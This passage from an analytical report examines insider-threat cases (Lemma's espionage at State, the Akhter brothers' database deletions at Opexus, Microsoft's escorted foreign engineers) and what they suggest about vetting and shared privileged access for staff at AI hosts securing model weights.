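| "U.S. Agency 1", probably the NRO | November 2020 to December 2021 | Not public | Possibly data analyst |
| State Department | 2021, probably September, to August 2023 | Not public | Help-desk technician and IT administrator, evenings |
| Justice Department | About May 2022 to August 2023, perhaps with earlier work | CGI, for at least one post | Contract management analyst, days |

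The overlap between State and Justice is well supported, because the agent described both jobs as current in August 2023, but its start date is less clear. Lemma left for Ethiopia in February 2022. The agent said Lemma came home on April 30 and went back to work in July, but also that he had been in his "current" part of the Justice Department since about May. Counting from July, the two jobs overlapped for at least thirteen months, apart from a second trip in the spring of 2023. The word "current" also leaves open the possibility that he had worked elsewhere in the department before.

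Lemma's job at State probably also overlapped with his work for the NRO. The agent did not name "U.S. Agency 1", but the list of agencies that the Justice Department published three years later suggests it was the NRO. HSToday (2023) reported that Lemma's LinkedIn page dated his part-time State job from September 2021 and listed work as a data analyst for an unnamed agency. If the page was accurate and the agency was the NRO, he worked for both at once for three or four months.

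He received access to compartmented information in July 2021, while he was at the first agency and shortly before the date listed on LinkedIn for his State Department job. That order would fit clearance reciprocity, but neither the affidavit nor the plea announcement states whether State relied on another agency's decision.

Lemma's case is firm evidence of overlapping cleared jobs, but only possible evidence of overlapping privileged access, which is what matters for engineers serving several AI hosts. *Maryland Man Working for the Government Charged with Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, describes him as an IT administrator at State and a management analyst at Justice. An analyst who works on contracts can have access to classified information without any special rights over the computers. The 2026 announcement calls him an information technology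 contractor at all three agencies, and allAfrica calls him an administrator at all three, but the earlier descriptions are more specific about his duties.

### What the help desk allowed

At State, Lemma worked for the Bureau of Intelligence and Research, the department's intelligence office, in a room approved for compartmented material. He could move classified files between classified systems and unclassified information from a classified system to an unclassified one. Both tasks gave him a legitimate reason to copy files and burn discs.

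Through State's classified system, he could also reach other agencies' portals. He was allowed to use them only when a State employee had specifically requested help with one. This rule was stricter than the practice in Jack Teixeira's unit, but it seems to have been mostly unenforced, since Lemma repeatedly opened the portals without a request and the system did not block him.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Lemma copied passages from intelligence reports into Word documents, deleted the classification markings and burned the documents to discs. On at least two evenings he used discs with green labels, which the State Department reserved for unclassified material. An unmarked document on a green disc looks like the kind of transfer he was authorized to make. Deleting the markings would also defeat software that searches for classification labels, such as the program Snowden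 described.

He also copied by hand, which no restriction on discs or printers would have stopped. On two evenings in August 2023, he wrote notes while reading Top Secret reports, folded the paper and put it in his trouser pocket.

### What he took and passed on

The agent gave several counts, which cover different activities and should not be added together:

- Between December 19, 2022 and August 7, 2023, Lemma copied text from at least 85 intelligence reports, most of them about Ethiopia.
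- In the same period, he opened at least 48 more that he had no need to know about.
- From July 2022 onward, he downloaded more than 100 documents containing classified information to discs.

*State Department Finds a Mole While Doing a Post Teixeira Review* (2023), a ClearanceJobs article by former CIA officer Christopher Burgess, adds the first two counts together and describes Lemma as taking information from 133 reports. The affidavit supports that for only 85 of them. The third count may include many of the same reports, since a single Word document could contain passages from several.

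All 133 reports were outside Lemma's duties. State confirmed that nobody had asked him to move classified text into Word, remove its markings or put it on a disc. The affidavit does not give the number of reports he opened for legitimate requests, so it isn't possible to work out what proportion of his activity was improper.

The reports came from agencies other than State, but the agent did not name them. The affidavit describes Lemma removing material from State's premises only, and accounts of the plea attribute no document to his work at Justice or the NRO. In August 2022 he sent Top Secret satellite imagery to an Ethiopian intelligence official. The imagery might suggest the NRO as its source, but he had left "U.S. Agency 1" eight months earlier and could have found it through State's network.

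It is unclear where Lemma got the earliest material. Jeanine Ferris Pirro, the US attorney for the District of Columbia, said he had supplied classified information for more than two years, which would mean he started before late August 2021. If he did not join the State help desk until September, as a LinkedIn page indicates, he must have taken the first material from somewhere else. Neither source gives a date precise enough to settle this.

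Lemma sent documents, photographs, maps and notes over an encrypted messaging app. The official sometimes asked about particular subjects, including the location of rebel supply centers, and Lemma replied that he had been working on that all week. Someone in Ethiopia logged in to Lemma's personal accounts on a day when he was at work in Washington. The agent thought Lemma had shared access to the accounts so that the two could exchange information without sending messages.

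Much of what he passed on concerned the war that began in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. He wrote to a conspirator in December 2021 that "we have to finish these people once and for all", and asked for drones later that day. An FBI official said the Ethiopian government had used his information in military operations. Snowden and Martin each took far more than Lemma's hundred or so documents, but even that many can do serious harm when they are chosen for a war in progress.

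It is less certain that Ethiopia paid him. The agent listed more than $55,000 in bank deposits between January 2022 and July 2023, some made soon after Lemma had copied reports or returned from Ethiopia. Burgess wrote that Ethiopia had paid him, which is a reasonable suspicion, but the affidavit does not trace any deposit to the Ethiopian government. Some of the money came from checks, and Lemma had two salaries.

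### A review prompted by another leak

The State Department discovered Lemma through a review prompted by Teixeira's arrest. Its Bureau of Intelligence and Research began the 60-day review of its most sensitive network in mid-April 2023 to find better ways to protect the data. According to a department statement quoted by HSToday, the reviewers came across signs that a contractor had removed and transmitted classified information.

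Lemma flew to Ethiopia on April 12, the day before Teixeira's arrest, and was back at his desk on June 16, so he was away for nearly all of the planned 60-day review. The reviewers probably found him through stored records rather than by monitoring him live. The department already had the evidence, but apparently nobody had examined it or acted on it.

State's records showed that he printed a classified document on February 6, 2022, and began downloading others that July. The review therefore found him nine to eleven months after the downloads began and at least sixteen months after the December 2021 messages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2023) initially underestimated the damage as well, dating the offenses only from about August 2022, whereas the plea goes back to 2021.

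Lemma returned to work in June and went on copying documents, even after investigators had identified him. They watched him leave with notes or discs on four evenings in August 2023, and on August 18 he completed about ten downloads, most of them Secret or Top Secret. They arrested him six days later. The affidavit does not explain the delay, but presumably they wanted evidence of espionage and not just of mishandled files. An agency that cuts off a suspect at once may never learn who was receiving the documents.

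### Did the controls after 2013 help?

Lemma's case shows how one intelligence office was protecting a network similar to the NSA's a decade after Snowden. It does not test the NSA's post-Snowden reforms, because they did not bind the State Department.

Detection does not seem to have become much faster since Snowden. His downloads went on for about eleven months, and State took about as long to find Lemma's. It might have taken longer without the Teixeira leak. The comparison is rough because Lemma copied far less, and a system that looks for large transfers is unlikely to flag a hundred documents copied over a year.

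On the other hand, State itself found Lemma, whereas outsiders exposed Snowden and the theft from the CIA, and reportedly Martin too. State could also reconstruct in detail what Lemma had done, including his deletion of markings. It kept good records but did not use them well. Lemma needed a request to open another agency's portal, so someone could have compared the requests with his visits and found any visits without a matching request.

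A ban on removable media, which the House committee favored after Snowden, would probably have exempted Lemma, because his duties included putting files on discs. Two-person control over each disc might have worked if the second person read the contents instead of trusting the green label.

Lemma's travel gave the government another chance to notice him. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, contractors with access to classified information must report foreign trips, contacts and bank accounts, and any application for a foreign passport. Prosecutors planned to show at trial that Lemma had given his government employer false information about his activities and contacts in Ethiopia, and had asked his handler for an Ethiopian passport. Bates ruled in May 2026 that they could use this evidence, but Lemma pleaded guilty before a jury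 heard it.

### What one agency could see of his work for another

State's records covered what Lemma did on its network, including his visits to other agencies' portals. Those agencies may have had records of the same visits. Nothing public suggests that any of them questioned why a State help-desk technician was reading so many reports about Ethiopia. They may have had trouble telling whether his work required it, since they would not have known which requests he was handling.

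There is no sign that State could see his daytime work for the Justice Department. State's review covered its own systems, and the affidavit cites no records from Justice's computers. Burgess noted in September 2023 that nobody outside the investigation knew whether Lemma had taken classified material from Justice. Justice's inspector general joined the investigation, so somebody probably checked, but the result is not public. Some of the evidence may never become public, because the government asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia for permission to withhold certain classified information even from Lemma's lawyers.

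Both of his employers would have known when he was away for weeks or months. Without sharing any secrets, either could have compared its own record of his absence with what he had told the other about his travel. The public record does not show whether either did, or whether each knew about his other job, though he listed the State job publicly on his LinkedIn page.

Comparing staff lists would reveal an overlap like Lemma's, provided the names on them are accurate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong admitted taking part in a scheme to obtain remote computer work with American companies and government agencies for people in China. He got jobs as a software developer by lying about his education and experience. Although this was a fraud case rather than an espionage case, it shows how comparing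 staff lists can fail. If one person works at two organizations under the names of two different hires, the lists will show no overlap.

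## The Akhter brothers: one vendor's engineers with access to many agencies' data

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter were engineers at Opexus, a Washington company that sells federal agencies software for managing public-records requests, audits and investigations. Comparing agencies' staff lists might not have exposed them either, because they had only one employer. In February 2025, minutes after Opexus fired both brothers, Muneeb began deleting its customers' databases.

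The Akhter case is the clearest example so far of one person holding privileged access to several organizations' data at once, although nothing public suggests that the data was classified, and Sohaib has said he never received the clearances he needed. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company supplied software and services to more than 45 federal agencies. It hosted some agencies' data on its own servers in Ashburn, Virginia, while others ran the software on their own machines. The brothers therefore probably had access to the data of fewer than 45 agencies, but these were separate customers that had not agreed to share staff.

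### From a stolen password to the deletions

Opexus maintained the Public Portal of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against workplace discrimination. On February 1, 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had submitted a complaint through the portal. Sohaib looked it up in the EEOC's database and gave it to him, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, and somebody then used it to log in to that person's email account. Well-designed systems store passwords only in a scrambled form that even an administrator cannot easily reverse, so the portal presumably kept at least some in a readable or recoverable form.

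On February 18 Opexus dismissed the brothers in an online meeting. At about 4:50 p.m. it disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection, and his attempt to get in five minutes later failed. Muneeb could still connect, and told his brother so. He deleted his first database at about 4:56 and a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) database two minutes later. By 5:52, according to the indictment, he had deleted about 96 databases. The brothers asked an AI tool for help when they did not know how to do something, and Muneeb also asked it how to erase the logs.

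That evening he copied about 1,805 EEOC files from his company laptop to a USB drive. Three days later somebody wiped both brothers' laptops by reinstalling the operating systems.

Accounts of the deletions differ. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the breach, attributed the destruction of more than 30 databases to the brothers, according to a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Claims Journal as *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). Prosecutors later gave a figure of 96, which is probably more complete, though no public document explains the difference. The Justice Department also wrote after the trial that the deletions took several hours, but according to the indictment they took less than one.

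### Verdict, pleas and sentences

On May 7, 2026, a federal jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking, and possessing a firearm as a felon. He faces up to 21 years in prison. Muneeb had pleaded guilty on April 15 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*.

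The department's page does not list the counts Muneeb admitted, but only two computer-fraud counts and two wire-fraud counts in the indictment fit its description. They concern the destruction of the DHS database, the taking of EEOC information, and a later scheme to break into people's online accounts. If those are the counts he admitted, his pleas do not cover the charge that he stole tax records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which remains an allegation.

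Neither brother appears to have been sentenced yet. The court originally set Sohaib's sentencing for September 9, 2026. The Justice Department lists a sentencing hearing on December 16 but doesn't say which brother it is for.

### What the agencies lost

| Agency | Loss or theft | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC | A complainant's password, about 1,805 files, and about 5,400 usernames and passwords | Sohaib's conviction for the first password; Muneeb's pleas probably cover much of the rest |
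| DHS | A database in active use | Probably Muneeb's plea |
| IRS | Tax and identifying information on at least 450 people, and at least 100 confidential reports | A charge apparently outside his pleas |
| General Services Administration | A database | Mandiant's report, according to Claims Journal |
| Export-Import Bank | A month of public-records requests disrupted | The bank's reply to a journalist's request |

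The list is probably incomplete. Inspectors general from fifteen other agencies and offices helped the inspectors general of DHS and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) with the case, according to the Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*. Their help does not prove that each agency lost data. Many of the deleted databases held records of public requests for government documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and others held agencies' investigative files.

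In March 2025 several agencies told Bloomberg that they had lost every request filed in the four days starting February 14. The deletions happened on February 18, so Opexus may have restored the databases from copies made on the 14th and lost whatever arrived in between. The Export-Import Bank had a longer outage, which affected requests submitted between February 18 and March 18.

The confidential IRS reports were about weaknesses in how other agencies protected tax data. If Muneeb took them, as prosecutors charged, he had information that could help someone attack agencies whose data Opexus did not host.

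According to the Justice Department, Muneeb kept using the stolen passwords long after the brothers lost their jobs. From about the spring of 2025 until his arrest that December, he tried the EEOC portal's usernames and passwords on other websites, got into hundreds of email accounts, and used one victim's airline miles to book a ticket. The indictment does not date the copying of all 5,400 passwords. If he made the copy before February 18, closing his account promptly that day would not have prevented any of this.

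### A seven-year check and an eight-year-old crime

In June 2015 both brothers pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to gain unauthorized access to protected and government computers. Sohaib had been an IT support contractor in the State Department's consular bureau, where he took passport and visa information belonging to friends, a former employer, and a federal agent who was investigating him. The brothers also planned to install a device at the department to give themselves remote access to its computers. Prosecutors said the brothers wanted to create and sell fake passports and visas.

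Muneeb was working in IT at DHS at the time. He had also illegally accessed federal data held by an employer in 2013, according to The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info*. People who already trust each other, like these brothers with jobs at two separate agencies, can combine their access without either one working in both places. Comparing the two agencies' staff lists by name would have revealed the connection only if someone had looked for relatives.

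A judge sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years. Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. The company told CyberScoop that it had checked the previous seven years of both men's backgrounds, as was standard in government and industry (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*). For Muneeb, that period began in October 2016, more than a year after his guilty plea. He was probably still in prison then, so carefully checking where he had lived and worked might have raised questions even if a search for convictions did not. News coverage of the crimes was also easy to find by searching for either brother's name.

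Opexus acknowledged that it should have done more. It has since extended its standard check to ten years, and the people responsible for hiring the twins no longer work there. A ten-year check would have found the twins' 2015 pleas when they applied but would miss them in 2026, so a longer fixed period only postpones the problem.

The convictions came to light when Opexus asked Sohaib to work with the FDIC's inspector general. The job involved sensitive bank data, so the FDIC required its own background check. The FDIC found the convictions and warned Opexus's chief information security officer that the brothers were an insider threat, according to five unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Opexus has not explained how it learned of the convictions.

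This differs from the gap in Snowden's clearance record, because the Akhters' convictions had been public for more than eight years. One customer's check found what Opexus had missed when screening staff for all its customers. Opexus held a federal certification for cloud services that requires companies to have a policy for screening staff, but a policy doesn't guarantee that the screening will find much. Cleared data-center engineers would probably face checks closer to the FDIC's, so the hiring failure is weaker evidence about them than the way Opexus arranged its engineers' access.

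### One account closed, the other left open

Opexus had already received the FDIC's warning when it called the brothers into the meeting, so it had unusually good reason to expect trouble. It also knew how to cut off access when dismissing someone, and did so for Sohaib, but this achieved little while his brother could still connect.

Opexus admitted that it had not handled the dismissals properly. An internal report found that the brothers had kept administrative access while they were being dismissed. The company later gave its human resources staff more training on its standard procedures, which suggests that it had suitable rules but someone did not follow them. The simplest safeguard would have been to close both accounts before telling either man he was fired.

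The CIA had made a similar mistake with Joshua Schulte when it withdrew his privileges but left one of his sessions open. Neither organization made sure that access had been removed on every system. Schulte used his remaining access days later, and Muneeb used his within minutes.

Even if Opexus had closed his network account, he would still have had equipment. The files he copied that evening came from his company laptop, so Opexus also needed to lock or recover it. Two days after the dismissal, according to the indictment, he tried at least three times to get into a DHS laptop. On February 24 he drove to Texas with a government identity card issued by an unnamed agency.

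The public record does not show whether the card still worked, or why he had the DHS laptop. But a vendor may not be able to cancel cards or lock computers that its customers issued. It has to tell each customer promptly that an engineer has left, and the customers then have to act.

### Sharing staff through a vendor

The Akhters did not need to be hired by an agency to reach its data. Agencies bought software and hosting from Opexus, and Opexus decided which engineers would maintain them. This kind of overlapping access can arise because it is cheaper for a software company to have the same engineers maintain a product for many customers. An engineer does not have to hold two jobs, as Abraham Lemma did, or keep old permissions after changing duties.

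Agencies may have found it hard to avoid sharing a vendor. In a letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2026), chairman Bill Cassidy noted that Opexus says it helps 78 percent of agencies process public-records requests. Two agencies with entirely different staff could still depend on the same Opexus engineer. To find the overlap, they would need the vendor's list of who has privileged access and which customers' systems each person can reach.

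Opexus could have divided its engineers among its customers, at some extra cost. Sohaib told Bloomberg that the company instead moved him frequently between tasks because his clearances had not come through. Frequent reassignment can produce privilege creep, in which an engineer keeps permissions from earlier tasks, though no public evidence shows which permissions he kept.

After his dismissal, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees, claiming that Opexus let uncleared staff work with their data and that everyone used the same username and password to reach the databases. He had an obvious motive to embarrass the company. The FBI looked into his claims but has not made its conclusions public. If he was right about the password, the separation between customers was weak, and Opexus had the same shared-password problem as the CIA.

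The customers also had to rely on Opexus to tell them what had happened. In one email the company wrote that it had no evidence the brothers had taken sensitive customer information, but Mandiant found that Muneeb's account had copied 1,805 files. Security experts at one affected agency objected to the contradiction. The EEOC learned of the breach of its Public Portal only around December 18, 2025, ten months after the dismissals, according to Government Executive's *EEOC experienced security incident involving contractor’s ‘unauthorized’ access, email says* (2026). Some people at the commission must have known of a related problem earlier, because its inspector general was already helping with the criminal investigation when the Justice Department announced the arrests on December 3.

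The equivalent for AI hosts would be a maintenance contractor or a supplier of management software that serves several hosts. Opexus kept many customers' data on its own servers, so one engineer could reach several customers' data through the company's network. But a contractor serving separate hosts would normally need access to each host's network, which gives the hosts more chances to stop a bad engineer, provided they don't all rely on the contractor's vetting.

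### Destroying data instead of stealing it

Most of the damage in the earlier cases came from copying. Schulte deleted log files, but apparently to hide a theft. Muneeb destroyed the records themselves. This took less than an hour according to the indictment's timeline, while Snowden and Lemma each collected documents for many months.

Several defenses against theft do little against this kind of sabotage. An administrator can delete an encrypted file without being able to read it, so customers who held their own encryption keys could still have lost their records. Disabling removable media would not have helped either, because nothing had to leave the servers. Two-person control could have helped if it had covered deletions as well as transfers.

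Sabotage is usually easier to notice than theft, since people soon complain when a system stops working. Both of Opexus's main products for government records had outages. Recovering the data, however, requires a recent copy that the same person cannot delete. A model's owner would need similar protection, because if every share is required to rebuild the weights, deleting one is enough to destroy them.

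Opexus told CyberScoop that it had helped customers restore their data, but its own investigation found that some of it was permanently lost. In February 2026 Cassidy asked the company whether it had recovered the deleted databases and which agencies the breach had affected. Opexus does not appear to have answered publicly.

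## Microsoft's cleared escorts and the supply of cleared data-center staff

For nearly a decade, Microsoft engineers abroad, some of them in China, helped maintain US Defense Department cloud systems that they were not allowed to log in to. Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands for them. The investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025. Whereas Opexus had given one set of engineers access to many customers' data, Microsoft divided the work between engineers who had the skill and escorts who had the clearance.

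Nobody has publicly shown that an escorted engineer stole or damaged anything, so the case adds little to the evidence on theft. It is more useful for showing how a large cloud company responded when a customer's rules excluded many of the company's engineers.

### How an escorted repair worked

The Defense Department requires anyone handling its sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, a US national or a permanent resident. The data in this case was unclassified, although some of it directly supported military operations. Unlike JWICS, these networks therefore did not require everyone to have a Top Secret clearance.

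When a Microsoft product needed fixing, an engineer in China might file a request to take on the job. An escort in the United States picked up the request, and the two met on an online call. The engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall or reviewing logs, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the federal system, often with little inspection.

Microsoft said its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". That is consistent with ProPublica's description, but a harmful command does the same damage if an escort pastes it in as it would if the engineer ran it directly. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said escorts would have no idea if a program called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious. He thought, however, that the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

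Erickson said the escorts were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords, customer data and personal information. They were better suited to that, since a person can recognize a screen full of customer records without understanding the code that produced it. He also said escorting created a recording and a witness, which would help investigators afterward but might not stop an attack.

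A current escort told ProPublica that an engineer could install an update that let an outsider into the network. The escort was sure someone would catch it, but not sure they would catch it before it caused damage. Training hadn't solved the problem, the escort said, because the engineers' work varied too widely for anyone to learn all of it.

Government guidance on maintenance in restricted offices already called for escorts who were cleared, authorized and technically qualified. Microsoft used a form of two-person control, but the escort often lacked the technical knowledge to check the engineer's work. Snowden's fellow administrator, who accepted his story about downloading patches, did have enough technical knowledge to understand it.

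### Why Microsoft used escorts

In 2011 the government set up FedRAMP, a program for approving cloud services. It required companies to show that staff working with sensitive federal data had suitable background checks. Microsoft had large operations in India, China and the European Union, and the Defense Department's citizenship rule excluded many of the people who knew Microsoft's products best.

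Indy Crowley, who negotiated with officials for Microsoft, said the officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. He considered this a nonstarter because the labor costs would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government. He called escorts "the path of least resistance". Another former manager, Pradeep Nair, said escorts let Microsoft "go to market faster".

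Microsoft did not respond to questions about Crowley's account, which gives no figure for the extra cost. If he is right, the company could have found or trained suitable Americans but did not think the contracts would pay for them. A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said that they had opposed the plan as too risky and that Crowley and a vice president had dismissed the concern. Crowley did not recall the discussion.

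Microsoft started using escorts in about 2016 and hired them through other companies. The first was Lockheed Martin, whose IT business merged with Leidos that year. ProPublica later identified two more suppliers, Insight Global and Accenture's subsidiary ASM Research. A project manager on the Lockheed contract had worried that the pay was too low to attract people with the "right eyes" for the job.

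In January 2025, Insight Global advertised for an escort at $18 to $28 an hour, according to a 2026 ProPublica podcast episode. Full-time, that is about $37,000 to $58,000 a year. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and the advertisement listed specific technical skills as "highly preferred" or "nice to have". "People are getting these jobs because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers," a current escort said. Insight Global replied that it checked applicants' technical abilities and that a clearance was only "one piece of the puzzle".

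The pay suggests that people with a Secret clearance were not especially scarce. ProPublica's researcher used LinkedIn to list more than 100 people who had worked at Insight Global or described themselves as escorts. Most had recently left the military with clearances. If there was a shortage, it was of people who had both a clearance and the skills to run a large cloud system.

### What Microsoft disclosed

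Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the escorts and that the government had approved them. Its February 2025 security plan, which ProPublica obtained, partly supports this. About two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, the plan states that a screened operator escorts any "non-screened personnel" who request access. It does not mention that the unscreened personnel could be foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could come from a staffing company.

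The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, accepted the plan. When ProPublica first asked about escorts, a DISA spokesman contacted more than three dozen colleagues and found that none had heard of the escorts. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, said the misunderstanding arose because officials had not asked the perfect question.

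Microsoft hired and paid an outside assessor, Kratos, to assess its compliance, as the approval process allows. Microsoft said it had demonstrated escorting to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee said the company was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos "vehemently" denied. Kratos did not answer when asked whether its assessors knew that the unscreened workers could be foreign.

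The government had also received at least one warning. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress in 2024. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three other people connected to the company, then closed the case that August and referred it to management. ProPublica found no proof for a theory Schiller has promoted that Microsoft was collaborating with the Chinese government, but he was right that the escort program existed.

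Microsoft also argued that escorting was only one of several protections. It pointed to an internal request-review process called Lockbox, automated code checks and monitoring. According to Fox News, it also said that everyone with privileged access had to pass federally approved background checks. These measures could catch some of what an escort missed, but Microsoft would not explain in detail how Lockbox worked.

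### The government's response

Three days after the first article, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. A Pentagon memo issued the same day also ordered a review of cloud providers' programs for detecting insider threats, according to GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*.

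The rules that followed were narrower than Hegseth's statement. In September 2025 the department limited work on its cloud systems to people from "non-adversarial countries", ProPublica reported. It also required escorts to be technically qualified in whatever they gave access to. Cloud companies had to log the commands and identify both the escort and the person escorted.

That last requirement matters for finding overlapping access. When an engineer works through an escort, the account belongs to the escort, so a list of privileged users doesn't include the engineer who chose the commands. The same engineer could direct repairs at several hosts without appearing on any of their lists. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorting in a separate cloud for other federal customers. Parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments used that cloud. It is unclear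 whether the same foreign engineers worked on both clouds.

In December 2025 President Trump signed a law banning people based in China and other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*). The ban also covers indirect access and makes no exception for people with an American supervisor, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*. Engineers covered by the ban therefore can no longer work on the Pentagon's cloud through escorts.

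Accounts differ on whom the ban covers. GovWin IQ describes a ban on citizens of the listed countries, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes one on people physically located there. A Chinese citizen working in Ireland would be covered by the first description but not the second.

The public still doesn't know whether the arrangement did any harm. In August 2025 Hegseth's office said its initial review was complete but would not describe the actions it was considering. Hegseth then sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and announced two more inquiries, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*. An outside auditor would examine the program and the code that Chinese engineers had submitted, and the department's experts would investigate whether anyone had tampered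 with its systems.

The Pentagon later told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether its investigation had found anything. In March 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began another audit, ordered by Congress, of access to the department's cloud systems by contractors in countries of concern (DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026)). No final report appears to be public.

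### How large is the pool?

The escort program is good evidence that cleared people with cloud skills were expensive, but it does not show how many there were. The available figures measure different things:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People with Top Secret clearances | More than 1.3 million in 2016 | Published count, now ten years old |
| Insight Global's escort team | About 50 | One escort's estimate |
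| Escorts' pay | $18 to $28 an hour | One job advertisement |
| Extra cost of using only US staff | Too high to be practical | Crowley's opinion, with no figure |
| People with both a Top Secret clearance and data-center skills | Unknown | None of these figures separates them out |

The count of clearances gives only a very loose upper limit on the number of cleared data-center staff in 2016, because it includes soldiers, analysts and managers who have never worked in a data center. Even a count of cleared data-center engineers would be too broad, because replacing a failed disk and rewriting the software that controls thousands of servers are different jobs, and an AI host would need people for both.

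Several cloud companies need cleared staff. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a shared contract to supply cloud services at every classification level. It is less clear whether the other three, like Microsoft, have used escorts. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record to ProPublica, and Oracle did not respond.

Pairing a scarce expert with a cheaper cleared worker lets a company get more work from its experts. It may also let one expert work on more systems, as the foreign engineers without clearances did through their escorts. A staffing firm that supplies escorts to one cloud company could offer the same people to another, though ProPublica did not report any escort working for two companies.

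### Do AI hosts need cleared staff?

The small pool of cleared engineers is a concern only if AI hosts require government clearances. The main standards for protecting model weights do not settle whether hosts should.

In 2024 the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five levels of security for AI developers. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, in practice the leading intelligence agencies. The report introduced this terminology and was a starting point for later standards, but hosts did not have to follow it.

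*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart et al., 2026) is a first attempt to turn the highest level into requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project whose participants include people from AI labs and data-center operators (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). Its goal is for labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so (SL5 Task Force, 2026). The standard is therefore a plan for companies that choose to adopt it, and does not show how they vet their staff today.

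The standard proposes five tiers of sensitivity for staff, with stricter vetting, monitoring and access limits at each higher tier. The SL5 Task Force describes this as the strongest practical private substitute for government clearances. But it lists as an open question whether private vetting is enough or the government would have to help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers.

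A host without classified work would have to find a federal agency willing to sponsor its engineers' clearances, or rely on its own checks. These may miss things government investigators could find, though Snowden's reinvestigation shows that official checks can be careless too.

If hosts require existing clearances, they will compete with intelligence agencies and defense contractors for the same people. Hosts that vet privately can instead train any engineer who passes, so the pool of workers can grow with demand. But they would not automatically have an equivalent of Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, so one host might reject an engineer without the next host hearing about it.

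Official standards are still in development. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft that examines threats to AI data centers and gaps in their protection (Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*). The draft responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centers, according to the law-firm summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda of a workshop that month lists talks on the SL5 standard and on a separate RAND standard for Security Level 3 (NIST (2026)).

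Hosts that serve the military may have less choice. The defense law that banned escorted access from China also orders physical and cyber security requirements for AI that the Defense Department buys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A host's staff will need clearances to run models on classified data, whatever the AI standards eventually require.

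## What the cases share and where they differ

The insiders described so far got their access in different ways, and only some of them reached more than one organization's secrets. The table also includes Microsoft's escorted engineers for comparison.

| Case | Employer | Role | Systems reached | Timing of access | Warnings missed | Time to detection | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Contractors to the NSA | Administrator, then analyst | NSANet and JWICS | Simultaneous, from one agency | CIA flag; a colleague's question | Almost 11 months from the first mass downloads | Documents leaked, number disputed |
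| Martin | At least seven contractors | Unclear | Unclear; documents came from four agencies | Successive jobs | Drunken-driving arrest; removal from an NSA contract | Nearly 20 years | Secrets kept at home, no known transfer |
| Schulte | CIA | Developer with administrator rights | One development network | One network | He had already restored his own rights once | Almost a year | Hacking tools published |
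| Teixeira | Air National Guard | Network technician | JWICS and other classified systems | Simultaneous, in one post | Four incidents in his unit | About 14 months from first posts to arrest | Secrets posted online |
| Lemma | Contractors at three agencies | Help-desk technician and administrator; analyst | State's network and other agencies' portals | Two jobs at once | Portal visits without requests | 9 to 11 months from the first known downloads | Intelligence passed to Ethiopia |
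| Akhter brothers | Opexus, a software vendor | Engineers | Several agencies' hosted data | Simultaneous, through one vendor | Guilty pleas in 2015 | Ten months before the EEOC learned of its portal breach | About 96 databases deleted, passwords stolen |
| Escorted engineers | Microsoft | Engineers abroad | Pentagon cloud, through escorts | Unclear | A hotline complaint in 2024 | Nearly a decade before the public knew | None publicly shown |

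### Four routes to several systems

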